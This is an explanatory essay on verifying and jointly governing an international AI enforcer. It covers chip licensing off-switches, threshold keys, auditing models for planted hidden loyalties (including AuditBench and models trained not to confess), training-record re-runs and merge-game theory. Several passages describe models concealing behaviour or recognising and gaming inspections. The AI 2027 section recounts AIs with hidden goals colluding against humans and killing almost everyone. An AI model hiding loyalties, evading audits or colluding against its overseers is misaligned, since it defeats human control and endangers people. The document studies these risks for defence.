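*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that would cover this case. Engineers would scatter thousands of small security circuits through each chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation. Each circuit would generate a random number, send it to whoever grants permission, and keep working only if it had recently received a valid licence for that number. The random number would stop the owner from reusing an old licence. The design uses this approach, known as a dead man's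 switch, because an "off" signal might never reach chips that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

If five of seven governments had to sign each licence, any three could shut down a seized data centre by not signing, but only once the current licence expired. With weekly licences, a government that seized the site just after a renewal could use it for a week. Hourly licences would cut that to an hour, but a broken cable or a cyberattack on three capitals could then stop the enforcer just as quickly.

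Such permissions avoid the slowness of running a split model, because signing a licence is a tiny calculation that the parties can do together in a practical amount of time without rebuilding the key. Techniques for this exist, but public standards are still at an early stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit methods for signing, decrypting and generating keys with a divided key, to help the US standards agency collect reference material. NIST was still hosting preview talks in October 2026, with full submissions to follow.

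The chips are further behind. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has built a prototype of multi-party control over training runs. Its open questions include who manages the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. Cloud companies already sell chips that can prove what software they are running, but these do not yet resist tampering by a state with physical access. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that the security device either show evidence of tampering or sit in an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in.

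In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will be robust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module with a high official certification. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips. Replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even if the design were flawless, rivals would wonder whether they could trust the factory that made the chips.

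### The atomic plan of 1946

American officials considered a similar problem before the Baruch Plan and did not expect locks to solve it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the State Department to support an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries would keep the safer work, such as medical isotopes and small research reactors.

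The consultants accepted that the Authority could never defend a plant against the country around it, and that United Nations guards would be "little more than a token". They proposed that the Authority's charter establish a "strategic balance" by spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. They also wanted the Authority to keep stockpiles small and, where feasible, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

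*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. The seizure would clearly warn other countries, which could use that year to prepare. The plan therefore tolerated theft as long as it was visible and slow to produce a military advantage. A threshold scheme is meant to make theft pointless, but it fails completely if the thief gets a readable copy.

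*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured Washington that at least its existing plants would remain on American territory throughout the transition, so a breakdown of the plan would leave the United States in a "favorable position". The builder of an enforcer would have the same advantage if members built the foreign data centres last. Its partners would be safer if those data centres were working before training began.

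### A plant that copies itself

The consultants' year of warning was the time a thief would need to process the material and build the bombs. A thief who obtained an enforcer's weights in readable form would already have the finished product. Copying a two-terabyte file, a plausible size for a very large model, would take about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The project could cap the data leaving each site, but the host country controls the cables and the power supply.

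The copying might also go unnoticed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a secret programme stretching from the mine to the bomb would be too vast to hide. A laboratory might find it similarly hard to hide training an enforcer from scratch, but a copy needs no training and could run on ordinary AI chips that the host already owned and used for business.

Dispersing the chips still helps. If Washington seized the American half of the chips in MacAskill's project, the other eight founders would have the remaining half and more than enough shares to decrypt the weights, so they could run the same model the same day. After that they would be at a disadvantage, because eight governments would have to agree on how to use chips scattered across their territories, while Washington could immediately use its half to develop a better model and let its lead compound.

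Licensed chips could restore part of the lost delay. If a government seized a data centre, the machines would stop within days, and to keep running the system it would need to defeat the chips' security circuits or move the weights to unlicensed hardware. This works only if the weights never leave the sealed area of the chip and the treaty accounts for other large stocks of chips, where the government would otherwise run its copy.

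Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement, closer to the thinking of 1946. A state's own designated chips would grant licences, and a foreign inspector would monitor all communication with those chips. The inspector could see when a licence was issued but could not block it. Under this arrangement, members of a joint project could quickly learn that someone was running the enforcer without permission, and no member could paralyse the system. They would still need some way to respond within hours.

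### Who may approve updates

The members would have to update an enforcer often to repair faults and keep up with newer models, and each update would reopen the question of who controls it. Shamir showed that members can replace all their shares without changing the key, so that a spy cannot combine a share stolen one year with another stolen the next. They can also add a member by creating another share. Removing a member is harder, because nobody can prove that a departing government has destroyed every copy of its share.

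The members could set different thresholds for different acts, including changes to the model itself. Seven states might require five signatures for each daily licence and six for any change to the enforcer's rules, so two states could veto a change. They might let four states restore an earlier version that all seven had approved if an update went wrong. Neither rule suits an urgent security repair, because a slow vote leaves the vulnerability open, while a low threshold for emergencies gives a plotter a reason to fake one. In MacAskill's plan, deploying a model is a major decision, so even a minor new version might need the consent of six founders.

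The software inside the chips needs the same protection as the weights. Chip makers normally sign their own updates. If an American manufacturer could do this alone, the US government might order it to sign an update removing the permission check, and the other members' shares would no longer matter. The members would need to divide the manufacturer's signing key too, and the company might object to foreign governments delaying its security fixes.

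A signature would prove that the enforcer was running exactly the file that enough members had approved, but it would not show how the enforcer would behave with the new weights. All seven governments could sign an update that contained a hidden loyalty, and every chip would accept it.

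## Letting rivals inspect the weights and the training record

Each government would want its own engineers to examine an enforcer, or an update to it, before signing. The engineers would have to check separately whether the running system is the one they examined (identity), whether the builder trained it as declared (provenance), and whether it secretly favours anyone (loyalty).

### Matching the running system to the approved one

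Engineers can use a cryptographic hash to check that two copies of a model are identical. The hash is a short number, typically 256 bits long, calculated from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the builder could give it to every signatory. The chips running the enforcer would regularly report the hash of whatever they had loaded, and any government could compare it with its own copy. The hash would also have to cover the software and standing instructions around the model, since these can change how the system behaves without changing the weights.

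This works only if the chips report accurately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose running the model inside the sealed area of a protected chip during both inspection and deployment, and confirming that the weights and code are the same each time. They expected minimal versions soon but, like Baker and colleagues, doubted that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

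A mathematical proof could replace trust in the chip. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that a given output came from a given model and input. The builder first publishes a commitment to the model, similar to a hash, so that the builder cannot substitute another model later. A state accused of a breach could demand such a proof before accepting the verdict. The proof would show that the approved enforcer had reached the verdict, though the state might still think the enforcer biased.

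None of these methods can show whether the builder has kept another copy of the weights.

### Searching the finished model for a loyalty

Inspectors can look for a hidden loyalty in a model by questioning it and watching what it does, or by studying its internal calculations (interpretability). Researchers test both approaches by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a contest of this kind in 2025. They trained a model with a scoring system it could exploit, which gave it a hidden objective (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025). Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). People cannot repeat such a contest once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models to examine.

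Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, ranging from obvious ones, such as constant flattery, to subtle ones, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each attempt it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

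With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful tool, which had a second AI write many different openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. On the hardest models, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent. Interpretability tools raised success from about 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest models, but on models with the strongest training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

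One planted behaviour resembled loyalty to a company. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation, and no interpretability tool helped. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the model treated staff from different companies.

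Ten guesses may be enough for a company looking for faults in its own product, but a government accusing another of planting a loyalty would need to be right the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour added through brief extra training may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. However, more capable investigators may make better use of the same tools.

Rivals inspecting an enforcer would have one advantage over this investigator: they would know whom to suspect. Lamerton and Roger measured how much that helps with their planted loyalty to a politician. They tried five ways of prompting each model, 30 times each. Knowing what triggered the loyalty did not let the auditors find it. Once they knew which politician to ask about, direct questioning exposed it in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts on the three main models. With a 10 per cent chance per attempt,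 an inspector would fail 30 times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time.

Persistent questioning by a suspicious rival might therefore work, but the same questioning succeeded in at most 3 per cent of attempts when the planted examples made up a smaller part of the training data. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the trigger also drew loyal-looking answers from one unmodified model in 70 per cent of its attempts, so a builder could dismiss a suspicious answer as something the inspectors had provoked.

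*Spilling the Beans* describes another method, which is to train a model to report its own hidden aims. Inspectors would need permission to retrain a copy of the enforcer, but they would not need access to its original training data or internal calculations.

Some recent models can also recognise when someone is testing them, a trait that Hua and colleagues deliberately produced in a model in 2025 to study it. An enforcer with a hidden loyalty could behave well whenever it recognised an inspection. If it recognised nine tests in ten, only about 100 of every 1,000 tests could reveal the loyalty. Tests might also be easy to recognise, since an enforcer connected to real data centres around the world would receive very different inputs from one in a test room. Theoretical work shows that a concealed behaviour can escape examination of the finished model altogether.

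Inspectors would learn more from the training record than from the weights. They can test a finished model in only some of the unlimited situations it could meet, whereas a training run has a fixed number of steps, and a planted loyalty must enter at one or more of them. For example, Lamerton and Roger's check of the training data succeeded where questioning the finished model had failed.

### Re-running parts of the training

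A complete training record contains the starting weights, the code, the data in the order used, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An inspector can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether the resulting weights agree with the saved ones.

Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original, so most proposals rely on spot checks. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' claims about their models, the scientist divides the run into segments, hashes the checkpoints and publishes a single hash that combines them. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will re-run. The draw uses a number that did not exist when the scientist published the hash, so the scientist cannot prepare those segments specially. The verifier measures how far the re-run results are from the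 scientist's checkpoints.

The protection depends on how widely the builder spreads the tampering. If inspectors re-run a share *f* of the segments and the builder has tampered with *m* of them, the chance that the inspectors miss all the tampering is about (1 − *f*)^*m*. If *f* is 1 per cent, they would miss it about 8 per cent of the time when 250 segments were tampered with, but about 90 per cent of the time when only ten were. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, a fixed response to a fixed trigger, in models with up to 13 billion weights. Their own planted loyalty needed many more examples than a backdoor did, which helps the inspectors. The builder might still concentrate the examples in a few segments near the end of training, so inspectors should probably re-run all of the final segments.

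*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes it harder to change the weights between checks. After every update, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers to get a much smaller table, then hashes that table. Anyone who alters the weights between updates must either change the hash or spread the alteration so widely that other checks can detect it. With 1 per cent of updates replayed, the system caught almost all attacks large enough to matter when the attacker spread them evenly. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long. However, the system relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own computer, and assumes the trainer cannot forge it. That may be a fair assumption about academics competing on a leaderboard, but an intelligence agency would have the means and the motive to break the program.

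### Why honest re-runs disagree

Another problem with re-running is that two computers can get different results even when nobody has cheated. Computers round nearly every sum, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips split it differently. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which such differences changed one model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

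If an inspector accepts small mismatches as rounding errors, a dishonest builder can disguise cheating as rounding error, but rejecting all such mismatches would mean accusing honest builders. Several groups have therefore tried to make the results match exactly.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights, fixing the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of every random number. Gensyn released the model with its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same numbers. Many volunteers could each check a few steps and together cover the whole run, which ends in a single hash. Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, the model had much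 less training than a comparable open model and performs worse.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this extra computing time. An exact sum is the same whatever order the numbers are added in, and chips working with very short numbers often produce exact sums anyway. The software checks with little computation whether each result is exact and recalculates only those it cannot confirm. In a test of 200 training steps on a model with 8 billion weights, chips from AMD and NVIDIA produced identical results. Across three models, training steps took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than the ordinary version at the larger input sizes. Both chip makers are American, so a Chinese inspector would want the same test on Chinese chips.

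*Hawkeye* (2026) takes the opposite approach and reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's chips on an ordinary processor, so that an auditor can match a training run even if its builder took no special precautions. Some frontier developers may already be taking such precautions. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. As Donaghy and colleagues point out, determinism means only that a calculation repeats exactly on the same machine. Inspectors could therefore repeat a training step on DeepSeek's computers but might get different results on their own machines.

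### What a perfect record would leave out

A successful re-run shows that the builder used the data it declared, but not that the data are harmless, so somebody has to read them. Lamerton and Roger's AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rated how suspicious they were. It still identified planted examples when these made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though it made more mistakes. A real training set might contain a few hundred harmful documents among a billion. A monitor that wrongly flagged one document in 1,000 would raise a million false alarms.

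The training record must also start early enough. If the builder began with a model it had trained privately, inspectors would be checking only the later stages, and a loyalty could already be present. Data written by an older model are also suspect. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments in which one model passed on its traits to another through data that looked harmless. The parties could avoid the first problem by generating the starting weights together at random. To avoid the second, they would have to exclude AI-written data or trace the training of the model that wrote them as carefully as the enforcer's.

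Re-running the declared training also does not rule out secret work done alongside it. Baker and colleagues propose measuring a data centre's power use to check that the declared work accounts for all its computing. They list data and code designed to fool partial re-running as a problem that still needs research.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In principle, the builder could prove that it had carried out every training step correctly without showing anyone the data or the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one such system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of a million steps would take more than 28 years to prove, and frontier models are far larger than that network. Pierre Peigné,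 Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang nevertheless argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible.

Liang and colleagues instead have the builder prove what score the finished model gets on a set of test texts. The builder commits to that model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the builder cannot train the model to do well on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

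Such a proof could expose a biased rule. Suppose China suspected that the enforcer raised more false alarms at innocent Chinese data centres than at American ones. After the builder had fixed the weights, China could submit records from innocent sites in both countries and demand proof of the false-alarm rate for each country. The test would catch a difference that appeared across ordinary sites, but it would miss a hidden loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances, unless China happened to submit a record that triggered it.

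*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the training method, which is part of what the checker verifies. That method is often a trade secret, so the builder would give away some of its know-how.

Records made by secure devices attached to the chips are a possible alternative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such records might one day show that a developer had trained a model to follow a particular constitution (a written statement of principles). Doing this without exposing the developer's secrets is still an open problem.

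### The disclosure dilemma

Checks that establish more about a model tend to disclose more of its developer's secrets. A hash discloses nothing, and questioning a model requires only access to it. Re-running the training requires the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. If the training is exactly reproducible, anyone with the full record and enough chips could produce an identical copy of the enforcer. Even a spot check can expose the model, because an inspector who repeats a segment from the last week of training must load a checkpoint that is almost the finished system.

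Full access would end the builder's monopoly by giving every inspector a copy of the weights. But it would also spread very powerful AI to every state that sent an inspector, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

AI companies already face a smaller version of this problem. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes METR's assessment of four companies. METR had to justify each question by its connection to a specific risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything it had learned. A friend of the staff member compared the assessment to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead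 of looking at the blueprints.

The post argues that secret loyalties would be much harder to insert if companies opened all their research, as one plan for a US-China agreement proposes. It concedes that this would practically eliminate the companies' intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

On-site inspection discloses less, because foreign engineers would run their tests at the builder's data centre and leave without any files. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access of this kind can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet, and they think staff interviews and whistleblower protection are likely to be effective. The inspectors would still remember what they had seen, and a month spent reading another country's training code could save their own laboratories years of experiments. They would also be testing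 on the builder's own machines. The builder might show them a clean model and run another one elsewhere, so after returning home they would need to compare the inspected model's hashes with those of the working enforcer.

A protected computer could keep the secrets from the inspectors as well. The builder would load the weights and the training record, and the inspectors would load their tests. The machine would run only software that both sides had approved and release only the agreed results. For checks on this scale, the parties would need a data centre they all trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose building small clusters that the parties guard together. Rivals would first have to agree on who designs and makes the equipment.

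Even with perfect equipment, this arrangement would suit some checks better than others. Re-running a randomly chosen segment is a fixed procedure that both sides can approve in advance, but a search for a hidden loyalty is harder to plan. The investigator in *AuditBench* succeeded by noticing something odd and following it up, which METR's questionnaire did not allow. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI could run these evaluations inside the sealed computer and report only its conclusions. The parties would then need to know that nobody had planted a loyalty in the auditor, though an auditor might be smaller and easier to check than the enforcer.

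Publishing the entire record would remove the need for trusted equipment, because everyone could repeat the checks themselves, as Donaghy and colleagues invite the public to do with their model. Publishing that model is harmless because it has only 1.6 billion weights. If the United States published an enforcer stronger than any other system, every government and many private groups would have it within days, and cheats could practice on their own copy until they learned how to avoid detection. Publishing a narrow AI verifier would be more reasonable because its abilities would be less dangerous in other hands, although cheats could still practice evading it.

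### Who could carry out an inspection

Many governments could afford the computing work. Suppose the enforcer's training took 10^27 FLOP and inspectors wanted to repeat 1 per cent of it. At $30,000 each, 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would cost about $30 million. They would finish the job in about nine and a half months at the 40 per cent efficiency that Donaghy and colleagues measured for standard software, but would need more than six years at the roughly 5 per cent efficiency of the team's reproducible software. More efficient ways of making results match could therefore decide which states can take part. Several states could also divide the work if each was willing to rely on the others' results.

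Skilled people are scarcer than chips. The METR staff member thinks researchers at competing AI companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to expose a violation. Most of these researchers work in the United States and China. They could also gain the most from what they saw, so a builder would have good reason to fear the best inspectors.

AI auditors may not make up for this shortage. The investigator in *AuditBench* and the monitor that read Lamerton and Roger's training data were both versions of Claude, made by a company that might well help build an American enforcer. Beijing would want its own AI auditors, but if the enforcer were more capable than every other system, those auditors would be examining a model more capable than themselves.

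A country without leading AI companies could send observers, hire an independent body or rely on the American and Chinese inspectors. Because their interests conflict, the American and Chinese inspectors would each have a strong motive to expose any loyalty the enforcer had to the other side, but little reason to report a bias that favoured both countries.

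## What a jointly built machine can guarantee in theory

Inspectors who arrive after a model is finished have to reconstruct what its builder did. Two rivals could avoid this by building the enforcer together and watching each other from the start. A joint machine is a system that two or more parties build this way and then entrust with agreed powers. The theory comes from online discussions in 2008 and 2009 about how AI systems might keep agreements with one another without a court, but much of the reasoning applies to any two sides that can agree on a program and give it control of their resources.

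### Secure joint construction

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have to keep watching managers who may pursue their own interests. Dai argued that merging would be much more attractive for AI systems. Two of them could build a third to serve both sets of goals and transfer all their information and property to it. They would need to check the new system only once, while building it.

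Tim Freeman, who took part in the same discussions, described how one machine could prove to another which program it was running. Both would watch a new machine being built to run that program, and the first machine would then hand over its resources to the new one and shut down. In 2009 Dai pointed out that two machines could merge by the same procedure if both original machines handed over their resources and shut down. He called the technique secure joint construction.

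Dai thought that checking a machine during construction would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI was running. The owner of an existing machine can display one program and run another, or alter the hardware beforehand. Election observers who see an empty ballot box in the morning and watch it all day know that only voters have put papers in it, while someone who receives a full box in the evening has to judge from the papers whether anybody stuffed it. Joint builders would also start with an empty machine and could account for everything that went into it.

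Joint construction also needs no trusted third party. Dai considered minds that could not merge but could rewrite themselves to share a common goal. They would need a way to confirm that each had done so, perhaps through a trusted third party, and he asked who would fill that role once only two groups were left. The United States and China would be in a similar position if no other state could check their most advanced systems.

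### The merge game

Participants in the 2009 discussion turned the idea into a "merge game", which can be built from any situation in which two sides each choose an action. Instead of choosing an action directly, each side submits a joint plan for both sides and a fallback for itself. If the two joint plans are identical, the joint machine carries out the plan. Otherwise each side plays its fallback.

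The prisoner's dilemma shows what this achieves. Suppose the United States and China can each restrain their AI programmes or race, with the following payoffs (the American one first):

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a machine, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.

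Suppose both submit the joint plan "both restrain" and the fallback "race". The plans match, so each country gets 3. If Washington submits a different plan, hoping to get 5, the plans no longer match and China races. Washington then gets 1 if it races and 0 if it restrains. If Washington changes only its fallback, the outcome stays the same, because the machine is carrying out the joint plan. China faces the same choices, so neither side can gain by deviating.

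The machine can enforce an agreement, but the game does not guarantee that the two countries will reach a good one. If each country insists on the plan that gives it 5 and the other 0, the plans never match and both get 1. Neither gains by giving in, because accepting the other's plan would give it 0 instead of 1.

The participants also worked out which bargains would hold. Each side has a security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, which is 1 in this example. A plan can hold if and only if it gives each side at least its security level. The plan may include a lottery, such as a coin toss between "both restrain" and "only the US races", which would give the United States 4 on average and China 1.5. China would still do worse by refusing, so this lopsided plan would hold even though the two countries began in identical positions.

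The limit does not come from how the machine works. The participants concluded that AI systems could enforce exactly the same bargains by reading one another's programs before acting, a method of cooperation other writers had suggested.

### Handing over first

Once the machine exists, one side might hand over its resources while the other keeps its own. Dai's solution was to program the machine to do exactly what the first side would have done alone if only that side hands over its resources.

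Suppose Washington hands over first and China does not. The machine races on Washington's behalf, so Washington gets at least 1, as it would have without the machine. China gets 1 if it races as well and 0 if it restrains, but would get 3 by handing over. Washington therefore loses nothing by going first, and China has a good reason to follow.

Governments would find this harder than machines would. A state cannot transfer its laboratories and armed forces in an instant, and a fallback written into a jointly built program would show its rival how the state planned to fight. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project about a race between American and Chinese developers, describes a gradual transfer in which the two countries replace their old AI systems with a jointly designed one. If a country broke off when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight that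 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. This protection would be weakest at the beginning, when the joint system controlled little of the infrastructure.

### What a leader can still demand

Joint construction can enforce a bargain, but it doesn't make the bargain equal. Suppose the two countries could share a total of 6 by cooperating, but the United States, which is ahead in AI, could secure 4 alone and China could secure nothing. The United States would refuse any plan that gave it less than 4, so the splits both countries would accept range from 4 for the United States and 2 for China to 6 and 0. If they divided the gain from cooperating equally, the United States would get 5 and China 1. If each could secure only 1 alone, the same rule would give them 3 each. The machine would carry out either split, so the American lead would still give the United States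 more bargaining power.

*AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen's critique of the scenario, gives a similar example with two AI systems. If they fought, there would be a 50 per cent chance that both were destroyed, 40 per cent that the stronger won and 10 per cent that the weaker won. Gatlen suggests that they might instead agree to a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of deleting the weaker system and a 20 per cent chance of deleting the stronger. Each would double its chance of surviving, and the stronger would still be four times as likely to win.

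In the worked example of Fearon's model, holding the whole prize forever was worth 10. Suppose a war would cost each side 2. Before the enforcer shifted the balance of power, each side could expect 3 from fighting, so any division that gave each at least 3 would hold. Once the builder's chance of winning had risen to 0.9, it could expect 7 from fighting, so the rival could hope for 3 at most. The rival would do better to concede everything than to fight.

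The rival therefore has a strong interest in building the machine jointly before the lead grows. But a leader that expects to pull further ahead gains by waiting, unless it fears that its rival will attack in the meantime.

A rival can improve its terms by reducing what the leader could achieve alone. If China could sabotage American data centres enough that the United States could secure only 2 alone, a split giving the United States as little as 2 and China 4 would hold. Gatlen thinks a weaker AI could still do this, for example by getting its government to threaten to bomb the stronger AI's data centres.

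Such threats work in the merge game because each side must play its fallback, however much that hurts it. But a government may not carry out a fallback that risks nuclear war, and a leader that doubted the threat would concede less.

### Why the machine should not average two sets of goals

Dai first imagined a joint machine that would pursue a weighted average of the two sides' goals. Two months later, Dai showed in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) that a side might sensibly refuse to merge on these terms. In one of his examples, one AI wants only to turn at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe into paperclips, and another wants only to do the same with staples. A machine that gave the two goals equal weight would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed. If its chances were 90 per cent with paperclips and 89 per cent with staples, it would always make paperclips,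 so the AI that wanted staples would refuse to merge.

Both parties might accept a coin toss, which would give each about a 45 per cent chance. But under standard decision theory, a coin toss between two outcomes is never worth more than the better outcome, so the machine would have no reason to toss a coin. The parties could instead draw lots beforehand and build the result into the machine.

Two governments might need such a lottery to decide something indivisible, like which country hosts the only control centre. Each could secretly choose 0 or 1 at random, and the United States would host if the sum was even. As long as one side chose at random, the other could not change the odds. They would have to reveal their numbers at the same time, because a government that saw its rival's number first could pick the result.

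Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. Dai described two AIs that find a locked safe and may pay a dollar to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A joint machine that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45. It would try neither, because 0.45 × 3 is only 1.35, so both AIs would refuse to merge.

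An enforcer that averaged American and Chinese beliefs might similarly fail to act on a suspicious data centre because each government was confident of a different explanation. These examples are a reason to give a joint machine definite instructions, such as a treaty's text and the action to take in each disputed case, rather than a blend of the two governments' aims and opinions.

### Where trained models break the assumptions

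In the merge game, the joint plan is a program that both sides can read. Two governments that built an enforcer together could confirm that they had the same file of weights, but they could not tell from the weights whether the model would obey the treaty. By watching the construction, they would learn which data and code went into the training, which would save them much of the work of examining the trained model afterwards. But honest training can still produce behaviour that nobody intended, so the two sides would be agreeing on a training method and hoping that it produced the plan. An ordinary program that refused to license chips above a fixed limit would come much closer to the theory, because engineers from both countries could read every line.

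Combining the goals of two trained models looks harder still. Gatlen argues that a model's values are fused with the rest of its structure, so they would be hard to extract and transplant into a successor. Gatlen estimates, by intuition, that even a superhuman AI would have about a 90 per cent chance of needing more than a year to do this accurately with its own values.

A less capable partner might also not understand what it was watching. Gatlen compares this to the "lemons" problem in economics, in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer too little for the good ones. Suppose the two sides could share a total of 6, and the leader could secure 3 alone and the follower 1. If the follower thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine will secretly give it nothing, it will want a promised share of at least 2, which leaves the leader at most 4. If it puts the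 chance at 75 per cent, it will want at least 4. The leader would then get at most 2, less than the 3 it could secure alone, so the deal would fail even if the leader were honest.

The theory also assumes that each side can watch everything that matters. Each would have to check the chips as well as the software at the construction site, and know that the other had kept nothing back elsewhere. Dai's merging machines hand over everything and shut down, but governments would still exist afterward, with territory in which to hide a second system.

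*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's sequel to the scenario, illustrates what such surveillance might involve. In the sequel, the jointly designed enforcer needs new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes almost a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, while intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared chips below 5 per cent of the total. Governments then fit large computing sites with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm nobody is training AI there. They lift the cable restrictions and gradually bring the data centres back online. The figures are invented, but a real agreement would also need some protection between signing and handover.

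The power to correct the machine poses a further difficulty. According to *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, it seems that an AI that people can shut down or change could not merge with one that people cannot change, or can change only in a different way. If Beijing alone could alter the joint machine, Washington would have no guarantee that the bargain would last. The two governments could require both to consent to every change, but then either could block the repair of a fault that favoured it.

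### The treaty AI in AI 2027

The theory treats each side as a single party that knows its own interests and acts on them. A government that relied on AI systems to design the joint machine would be trusting them to bargain on its behalf, and *AI 2027* describes what could happen if they pursued their own interests instead.

In the scenario's race ending, the leading American AI, Agent-5, secretly serves the interests of its predecessor, Agent-4, whose makers failed to align it with their wishes. The leading Chinese AI, which also has hidden goals, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other's interests against people. They then help drive an arms race. In 2029 the American and Chinese governments agree to end it by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries and everyone else to flourish.

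The two AIs propose this agreement and design the new system and its hardware. International monitors watch the United States replace Agent-5 on all its chips, and China follows a similar procedure. The monitoring apparently works, since the scenario mentions no hidden chips or broken promises. Consensus-1 is a real compromise, but between the goals of the two AIs rather than those of the two countries. It has no rival left, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

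In the merge game, the players were the AIs, and the governments supplied the resources. The two joint plans matched, and the machine carried them out. *AI 2027* nevertheless presents joint design as a promising way to enforce treaties once developers can reliably control very capable systems. It argues that anyone who could train a superintelligence to follow a written specification could also train it to follow a treaty. The race ending shows how joint design could fail if governments used it before such control was possible.

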